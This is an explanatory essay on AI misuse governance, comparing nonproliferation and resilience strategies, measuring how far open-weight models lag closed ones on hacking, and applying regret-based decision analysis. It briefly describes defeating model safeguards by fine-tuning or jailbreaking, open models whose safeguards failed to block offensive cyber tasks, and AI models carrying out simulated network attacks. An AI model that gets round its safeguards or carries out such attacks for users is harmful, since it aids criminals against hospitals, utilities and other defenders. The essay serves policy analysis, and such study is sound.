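# AI governance measures that hold up whether or not dangerous capabilities spread

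## Whether dangerous AI capabilities stay scarce or spread

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and public programs that shape how people build and use AI. Part of it deals with deliberate misuse, such as a criminal, terrorist group or hostile government using an AI system to break into a power grid or make a pathogen. Governments can respond with controls on computer chips, limits on who may use a new model, liability rules, or spending on defenses such as vaccines and better-maintained software. Which of these measures are worthwhile depends partly on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. They may stay with a few firms and governments for years, or reach almost anyone within months of first appearing, and nobody yet knows which will happen.

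### Models, weights and dangerous capabilities

The systems at issue are large general-purpose models. A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialized chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

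Some developers keep their models' weights private. Users then reach the model only through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall such a model after release. Users can also get past its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further) or jailbreaking it (writing prompts that defeat the safeguards). The strongest models have so far mostly been closed, with open ones following after a lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a comparison by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months on hacking skills.

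A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would help a person cause mass harm, such as hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The same ability can help defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, gave it to companies and organizations that maintain critical software,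 and warned that others would have similar abilities before long.

The biological example is less dramatic and harder to judge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols, and working out why an experiment failed. These abilities are a great help to a graduate student and might also help someone trying to grow a pathogen. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several leading developers have added restrictions to their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That is a weaker claim than saying the models would help. Making a working weapon takes more than good answers to laboratory questions,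 and people disagree about how much more.

### The two futures, and the range between them

Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to people its first developers do not supervise. In the scarce future, dangerous capabilities stay with a few firms and governments for years, while in the widespread future they become generally available within months or a year or two.

Scarcity and spread are the ends of a range, and the world may well land between them. A capability could stay scarce for three years and then spread everywhere at once, or it could reach intelligence agencies long before it reached lone amateurs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare analysis of open-weight release, distinguishes quantities that debates tend to conflate: the lag between the release of a closed model and a comparable open one, the time a particular group needs to get an adequate substitute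 by any route, and the attacks actually carried out. Stolen weights, a foreign supplier or a rented account can all serve as substitutes. A restriction that barely slows a well-funded state might therefore stop an amateur for a long time.

Different capabilities can also spread at different speeds. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, notes that computing power, data, talent and cost affect the spread of autonomous drones and language models differently. Hacking capabilities can spread unevenly too. In 2026, British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to be the best open-weight system yet at offensive cyber tasks. It still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed the hardest levels of a test of turning browser flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi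 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not block the offensive work it was capable of. So a government could find that AI capable of routine hacking is close to widespread while AI that can carry out the most sophisticated attacks, or help with pathogens, is still scarce.

### The case for keeping dangerous AI scarce

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, makes the fullest argument for restriction. It argues that rival states can deter one another by threatening sabotage, because threats can influence a government's intentions. Terrorists are less predictable, so the paper argues that the only dependable approach is to limit what they are able to do. It calls this policy nonproliferation, after the long effort to keep enriched uranium,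 chemical precursors and dangerous germs out of terrorists' hands, on which the policy is modeled.

Their plan has three parts. Compute security means tracking high-end AI chips and preventing smuggling through licenses, inspections and chips that report their location. Information security means protecting the weights of the strongest models from thieves and disloyal insiders. AI security means putting safeguards on models that the public can use: training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and checking the identity of customers who want access to sensitive abilities. They also propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

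All of this depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that society should let a technology spread freely when it helps defenders more, but they deny that AI does so in biology and critical infrastructure, the two areas that matter most. A new cure takes a long time to develop while a pathogen copies itself, and many viruses still have no cure. Operators of power and water systems often run software that goes unrepaired for years or even decades, because the system cannot stop for an update or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. An attacker needs only one neglected flaw, so the defender has to find them all. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite its limited expertise, and ask what a similar group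 might do with an expert AI assistant.

They consider it implausible to secure model weights against the most capable states, and aim only to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders. Each layer of protection is supposed to catch some of what the others miss. They worry more about the release of weights than about theft by a rival superpower, because release makes the model permanently available to everyone.

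### Toner's reply: a fixed level of danger gets cheaper

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, rejects the conclusion that only a strict and lasting nonproliferation regime would be enough, though she accepts most of the premises behind it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she grants that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people want to carry out such attacks, and that society is not ready to stop them reliably.

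The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once someone has reached it. Policies can therefore have two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are strongest at the time. For example, a government may want to know how fast the leading companies are moving, or to limit how many countries can compete with them. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid, however cheap that ability becomes. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, because a group that wants to release smallpox could use an older model if it were capable enough.

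Toner explains the difference with an imaginary history of the atom bomb. Suppose that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium a small bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors would have to watch only large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become increasingly invasive and catch less and less. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but Toner says AI has, since a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

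The same tool can thus work for one aim and fail at another. Toner writes that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of players who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier training run may take.

Instead of an indefinite barrier, Toner proposes an "adaptation buffer," the lag between frontier models and widely available ones. Defenders can use this time to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. They might help utilities rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment, though Toner offers these only as rough examples and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the wide release of a new capability and by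 forecasting it earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues could make a stronger objection about biology. If no preparation can keep up with an engineered pathogen, time to prepare is worth little, and a longer barrier, even a leaky one, begins to look better than a short one. Toner's cost argument shows that the barrier will weaken, but not that society will be ready when it does.

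### Brittleness and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose nonproliferation more strongly than Toner does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and monitoring data centers becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They also argue that nonproliferation can do harm. If it leaves a few companies supplying every application, a weakness in one model exposes all of them, much as computer worms exploited the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on nonproliferation also neglects the defenses it would need after a leak.

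"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Hardening, which means making society harder to damage or quicker to recover, is a similar idea. The paper argues that a model usually cannot distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one, because the harm lies in what the sender does next. Mail filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

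Kapoor and Narayanan sharpened their case against nonproliferation in 2026, after the Mythos announcement, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and AI has none as hard to get around as enriched uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also rejects the nuclear comparison. It argues that chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips to China on a large scale, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government that pursues nonproliferation anyway to keep adding restrictions, from licenses for releases to limits on open-weight models and perhaps on the movement of researchers. They point to the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which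 included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled those rules back, and encryption went on to protect online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan are most confident in defenders when it comes to software, where automated tools have for years found flaws faster than any human and defenders have used them well. They are less confident about the systems that worry Hendrycks and colleagues, conceding that hospitals, schools, power grids and small agencies are poorly defended. Hendrycks and colleagues in turn concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. The two camps are therefore closer on hacking than they first appear, and the open problem is the places where nobody installs the fixes. On biology, Hendrycks and colleagues focus on how slowly cures arrive once a pathogen is loose, while Kapoor and Narayanan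 focus on the materials, equipment and hands-on skill an attacker must acquire first, each of which gives the authorities a chance to step in.

Resilience also has a political weakness, which its advocates acknowledge. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan rate the US federal government poorly on all three. Issuing an order to a handful of AI companies is far easier.

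### Where the sides agree

Everyone in this dispute accepts that misuse is a real risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risk of bioweapons is real, although they deny that it is unique to AI. All of them speak well of screening DNA orders and see some use in delay. Toner values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private until open equivalents follow months or years later. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access might help in the short run, and they call Anthropic's early access for defenders important but insufficient. The disagreement is over how long a barrier can last, how much it limits freedom and competition, and whether it crowds out preparation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing weak infrastructure.

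Toner's argument for adaptation concerns people who misuse AI, and Toner is much less hopeful that society could adapt to losing control of the AI itself.

Delay and preparation each affect how useful the other is. A month of delay helps a government more if it uses the time to fix weaknesses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a society's resilience as part of the test for release, so a model that is tolerable in a well-prepared society may be intolerable in a less prepared one.

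Officials already have to act without knowing whether dangerous capabilities will stay scarce or spread. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month, according to an article in Lawfare. A government that relies only on restriction has little to fall back on if the weights leak, while one that relies only on preparation may lose a year or two of useful delay. Officials therefore need to ask what each measure would achieve if the future its backers expect does not arrive.

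## How long a capability takes to spread

A dangerous capability can spread by several routes, and researchers have carefully timed only one of them, the release of open-weight models.

### Routes of spread

Building an equivalent model from scratch is the most demanding route, but better methods keep making it cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in a year, $2.8 million in two years and less than half a million in three, even if chips got no cheaper. Earlier estimates were lower. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites one in which efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, and another in which the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about a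 thousandfold in five years. Kembery calculates that on the second trend, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029, though progress in small models could hit a ceiling before then.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown use the term "access effect" for the way more efficient training lets more people afford a model of a given ability. The biggest spenders can use the same improvements to build stronger models. A small criminal group would need data, engineers and secret company methods as well as money, so cheaper training probably helps rival companies and governments more than amateurs. Running a trained model gets cheaper too. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 result that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the most capable models within a year or less.

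Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. This costs much less than working out the same abilities independently, and closed developers try to detect and block it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance and its rivals work out how it was done, with distillation speeding them up. But a model can learn by distillation only what appears in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing attack code. If the closed models refuse to write such code, their answers contain little of it to copy.

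Someone who steals a model's weights gets the full capability at once, without any of these steps. The thief has good reason to keep the copy secret, so the capability may spread to only one government or gang. A theft can also happen before the public knows that the model exists. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The measurements below exclude theft because nobody publishes the date of a successful one.

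Open release reaches the most people, including those who could never train, distill or steal a model. It also lets outsiders improve what the model can do, even months later, for example by building a better harness, the software that lets it run commands and work through a long task. The consulting firm Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model alone understates the risk, because attackers use it with a harness and other hacking tools.

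More training can have the same effect. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a developer does after the main run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 found known software flaws more reliably than the leading American models, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark. It still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at turning flaws into working attacks. Others with the weights, the money and the skill could attempt something similar, though Z.ai knows its own model best. Testing an open model at release therefore cannot show how dangerous it will become.

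### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first closed model that scored as high on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, then 64 days old. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on launch day is a low point, because it grows by a day every day until the next strong open release.

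Epoch AI applies the method to its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch, applies it to a version of the index limited to hacking. AISI uses its own hacking tests. A separate comparison divides 17 benchmarks into those with public questions and those with private ones.

| What the tests cover | Published | Lag |
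|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at launch, Raschka | December 2026 | 64 days |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo (the leading American open model) at launch, Raschka | December 2026 | 175 days |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
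| Hacking, open models from January to September 2025, AISI | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, open models from spring and summer 2026, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks with public questions | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight benchmarks with private questions | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

AISI's figure is the most relevant to misuse and comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight for an expert. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models from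 four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched one from five months earlier.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack without human help. AISI's main range is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. The model has to scout the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally carry off data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges to compare. When a model stalls, it is also unclear whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long job. No security staff were trying to stop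 the attack, so these results cannot show how a model would do against a well-defended company.

The open models were also cheaper. A run on the range used up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for. AISI puts the cost at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. At those prices an attacker can afford many failed attempts, so a model that succeeds one time in ten may be nearly as useful as one that always succeeds.

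### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from which abilities the tests measure. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out, according to Raschka. It scored 32.2% at turning software flaws into working attacks, while the best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). On the 32-step range, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The later steps are longer and harder, so the step counts understate the gap. The general index would have misled a government worried about hacking. A government worried about pathogens can learn little from any of these figures, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

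Public tests also make open models look better than they are. Developers may train on questions similar to those in a well-known benchmark, or fail to filter the benchmark's own questions out of their training data, and scores then rise faster than the model's ability. Private questions are harder to train on, which is probably why the lag on them is nearly twice as long. But that lag of 8 to 10 months may be an overestimate. Private testers often rent open models from outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Cloutier and colleagues see the weakness of public benchmarks in their own use of the models. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

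Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, while Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues, who measure the lag differently, conclude that it halves with each era of language models. In their account, an era begins when a closed company makes a leap, and the lag is the time an open model takes to match the first closed model of that era. That took about eight and a half months for the "reasoning" models that began with OpenAI's o1, and about five for the models that work as agents. Three eras are a weak basis for a forecast, and their measure doesn't count any progress the leaders have made since the leap.

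The lag in months can also understate the gap in capability. In May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by four months on Epoch AI's index, which corresponded to 8 points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures probably differ because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to pass a given score usually passes it by some distance, which widens the gap in points but not in months.

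All these methods also measure only the gaps that open models have already closed, so the average leaves out any jump that no open model has matched. This mattered in 2026, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. In July, AISI said its lag estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

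By December an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had apparently matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither finished the hardest one. That is a lag of about five months from Mythos 5, or seven from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and cost about $42 per successful run. The test covered attacks on networks, so it doesn't show whether the model could also find thousands of unknown flaws, as Mythos Preview did.

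### What a delay is worth

Suppose defenders need H months to prepare for a capability, counting from the day it first appears in a closed model. Call the lag before it reaches an open model L, and the extra months that policy adds D. Attackers get the capability after L + D months, and defenders are ready after H. The period in which attackers have it and defenders are not ready is therefore

exposure = H − L − D months,

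or zero if the result is negative.

If H is 12 months and L is 6 months, roughly the lag for hacking, society is exposed for six months without any policy. If a government or company adds a three-month delay (D = 3), exposure falls to three months, so each month of delay shortens it by a month.

If the defenders need only five months, they are ready a month before the capability spreads, whatever the policy is. The delay achieves nothing, and users who wanted the model for honest work wait three months for it. With H = 7, the first month of the delay closes the gap and the other two are wasted. When H is greater than L, the useful part of a delay is at most the smaller of D and H − L.

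In the last case, defenders never prepare, so the harm starts in month nine instead of month six and then continues. Three months without attacks have some value, but the delay only postpones the problem. This is a real possibility. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, thought the world was only months from AI models that would greatly speed up cyberattacks. Meanwhile, political infighting in Washington and confusion in industry over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

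In the formula, taking a month off H is as good as adding a month to D, but in practice the two differ a great deal. A delay has to be arranged again for each new capability, and it gets harder to arrange. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it holds back useful applications along with harmful ones. A company that holds back its own model cannot hold back its competitors' models, whereas faster preparation does not need their cooperation. Delay can even raise H if it leads officials to neglect preparation, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If a three-month delay makes the problem look less urgent and preparation takes 15 months instead of 12, exposure is six months, the same as without the delay.

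H also differs between defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If a hospital needs five years to replace its old equipment, a three-month delay reduces its exposure from 54 months to 51. A software company that updates its product every few weeks might need no delay, though its margin can still be small, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users receive the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

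L varies too, because a restriction slows some attackers much more than others. For a state that steals the weights, L is zero, or negative if the theft comes before the developer announces the model. For an amateur who needs someone to write easy-to-use software around an open model, L is longer than any lag in the table. Each kind of attacker therefore needs a separate calculation.

### The objection from speed

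Toner's adaptation buffer relies on H being finite and not too large compared with L. The strongest doubt about this comes from people who expect AI to improve much faster than it has so far. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, making present estimates of its limits irrelevant. If that is right, the lag may still be six months, but AI will change far more in that time than it does now.

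There is already some evidence of this in hacking. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. If open models trail closed models by six months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long at the slower rate and 2.4 times as long at the faster rate. Defenders get the same six months' warning in both cases, but at the faster rate they have to prepare for a larger increase in capability.

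Fast spread does the most damage when new threats arrive faster than defenders can deal with them. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, each spreads six months later, and the same defenders need 12 months of work on each and can handle only one at a time. They finish with the first in month 12, six months after it has spread, and with the second in month 24, twelve months after it has spread. For the third, the gap is eighteen months. Delaying each capability's spread by three months cuts these gaps to three, nine and fifteen months, but the backlog keeps growing. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short in this situation. Toner's other worry is a sudden improvement in existing models, for which GLM-5.3's gains from further training are a small precedent.

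Much depends on whether defenders speed up too. They can use the same AI to find flaws, as the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview can. That shortens the part of H spent finding problems, but it does much less to speed up repairing power systems or developing cures, the slow work that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most. AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users determine how quickly people take up AI, and gives hospitals as an example of cautious users. Criminals can try new tools without institutional approval. So there is reason to expect faster progress to help attackers sooner than it helps the defenders who are furthest behind.

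Delay can still be useful. When H is much larger than L, every month of delay is a month without exposure, and the forecasters at AI Futures Project themselves value early, imperfect controls for the extra time they provide. But the objection undermines the hope that defenders can prepare for each capability separately and finish before it spreads. They have a better chance with work that protects against many threats at once. If defenders in the example spent the 12 months building a system to install any security fix within days, the second and third capabilities would not each need another 12 months, and the queue would stop growing.

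## How to test a measure against both futures

Officials have to fund a measure before they know how fast dangerous capabilities will spread. They can still estimate how each option would turn out if those capabilities stay scarce and if they become widespread, and look for one that would be acceptable in both cases.

### Regret

The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. Suppose a government is considering controls, which try to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, and hardening. It can adopt neither, one or both. The figures below are invented. Each loss combines the cost of the measures with the harm from misuse they fail to prevent. A loss of 10 might stand for $10 billion.

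| Choice | Loss if scarce | Loss if widespread | Regret if scarce | Regret if widespread | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Controls only | 20 | 110 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Hardening only | 25 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 33 | 70 | 13 | 10 | 13 |

Controls cost 10. In the scarce future they cut the harm from 30 to 10, for a total loss of 20. In the widespread future they prevent nothing, so the government loses 110 instead of 100. Hardening costs 15 and cuts the harm to 10 in the scarce future and 45 in the widespread one. Doing both costs 25 and cuts the harm only to 8 in the scarce future, because the two measures stop many of the same attacks. In the widespread future the harm is 45, the same as with hardening alone.

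An option's regret in each future is its loss minus the smallest loss in that future. The smallest loss is 20 in the scarce future (controls) and 60 in the widespread one (hardening). A government that did nothing and then saw capabilities spread would lose 100 when it could have lost 60, so its regret would be 40.

The minimax regret rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest. Here that option is hardening, with a worst regret of 5. The rule doesn't require anyone to say how likely each future is.

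Hardening is a robust measure in this example, meaning it is worth its cost in both futures. It beats doing nothing by 5 in one and by 40 in the other. Controls are a wasted measure in the widespread future, since the government spends 10 and gets nothing for it. If they also added to the damage, they would be "harmful if wrong." For instance, if officials relied on controls and let existing defenses decay, the loss might be 130, and the regret would rise from 50 to 70.

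An official who is willing to guess at probabilities can compare expected losses instead. If p is the chance of the widespread future, controls have an expected loss of 20 + 90p and hardening has one of 25 + 35p. Controls have the smaller expected loss only if 55p is less than 5, which means p is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Hardening has a smaller loss than the other two options in both futures, so it is better than either of them at any value of p.

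### When hardening needs more time

The example assumes that the government can finish hardening before capabilities spread, but preparation often takes longer than the lag. Suppose hardening finishes in time only if controls extend the lag. Hardening alone then cuts the harm in the widespread future from 100 to 85, and adding its cost of 15 brings the total loss to 100. The other losses stay the same.

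| Choice | Loss if scarce | Loss if widespread | Regret if scarce | Regret if widespread | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Controls only | 20 | 110 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Hardening only | 25 | 100 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 33 | 70 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Doing both controls and hardening now has the smallest worst-case regret of the four options, while controls alone still have the largest. Controls are worthwhile only because hardening uses the time they gain. A government that judged measures one at a time would reject controls in both examples, and in this one it would lose 30 more than necessary if capabilities spread. Officials therefore need to test combinations of measures as well as single ones, and to find out how long each kind of preparation takes.

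### Robust Decision Making

A small table is enough to compare four choices across two futures, but real decisions involve dozens of uncertain quantities. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed Robust Decision Making for such cases around 2000. Analysts use it to find policies that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures, without first estimating which future is most likely.

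An early study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert shows how it works. They asked whether governments should use a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both or neither to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They listed the options, goals and uncertainties, then built a computer model linking them. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly clean technology would get cheaper as more people adopted it.

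Robalino and Lempert then had a computer search for combinations of inputs that differed as much as possible but still reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. This gave them 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. They ran each policy in every future and calculated its regret.

They then looked for the conditions in which each policy did badly. The two options without a tax consistently did worse than the two with one. The tax alone did best when new technology spread easily and climate change did little damage, and the combination of tax and subsidy generally did best otherwise. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax alone in the cases where the tax alone was better, but the tax alone was much worse in the others. Robalino and Lempert concluded that the combination was probably the more robust choice. They then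 had a computer search for plausible futures that would overturn this result, and it found none. When such a search does find one, the analysts revise the policy and start again.

Revised policies are usually adaptive. They set out what to do now, which signs to watch for and how to respond to each. In the climate study, the tax went back to its starting level if the economy fell into recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had caught on or clearly failed.

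An analyst could treat the hardening example in the same way. The two tables differ only in the loss from hardening alone in the widespread future, which is 60 in the first and 100 in the second. Trying every value in between shows that hardening alone has the smallest worst regret up to 83, and that doing both is better above that. The government could then ask its engineers whether they can keep the loss below 83 without extra time, which is a more useful question than whether capabilities will spread. An adaptive policy might start hardening at once and add controls if hospitals and utilities fell behind schedule.

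### Objections to robustness and regret

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether Robust Decision Making can do without probabilities. Advocates of the method prefer a policy that does well in more futures, but the number of futures depends on how the analyst divides them. Suppose an analyst splits the widespread future into three, in which capabilities spread through open release, theft or cheap training, and leaves the scarce future as one. A policy that works only when capabilities spread now succeeds in three of the four futures, although nothing about the world has changed. Counting the four futures equally amounts to giving each a 25% chance.

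Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply to the objection that counting futures amounts to assigning them chances. Analysts can instead count the reasonable probability estimates under which a policy does well. If no estimate is uniquely correct, counting them is not the same as assigning chances. But Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, and they find the objection harder to answer when analysts count futures directly, because exactly one future will happen.

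Minimax regret avoids this problem because it considers only the worst case, so splitting a future into three identical ones changes nothing. It has a different weakness, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe with an analogy to elections. Regret compares each option with the best one available, so a new option can change the ranking of the old ones even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the second table had a fifth option, a plan to keep every strong model inside one secure government site. Its loss would be 2 in the scarce future, where nothing leaks, and 200 in the widespread one, where something does.

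The new plan has a worst regret of 130, so the government rejects it. But the plan lowers the smallest loss in the scarce future from 20 to 2, which raises the worst regret of doing both from 13 to 31. Doing nothing and hardening alone still each have a worst regret of 30. Doing both was the best choice under minimax regret, but it now ranks below doing nothing because of a plan that the government has already rejected.

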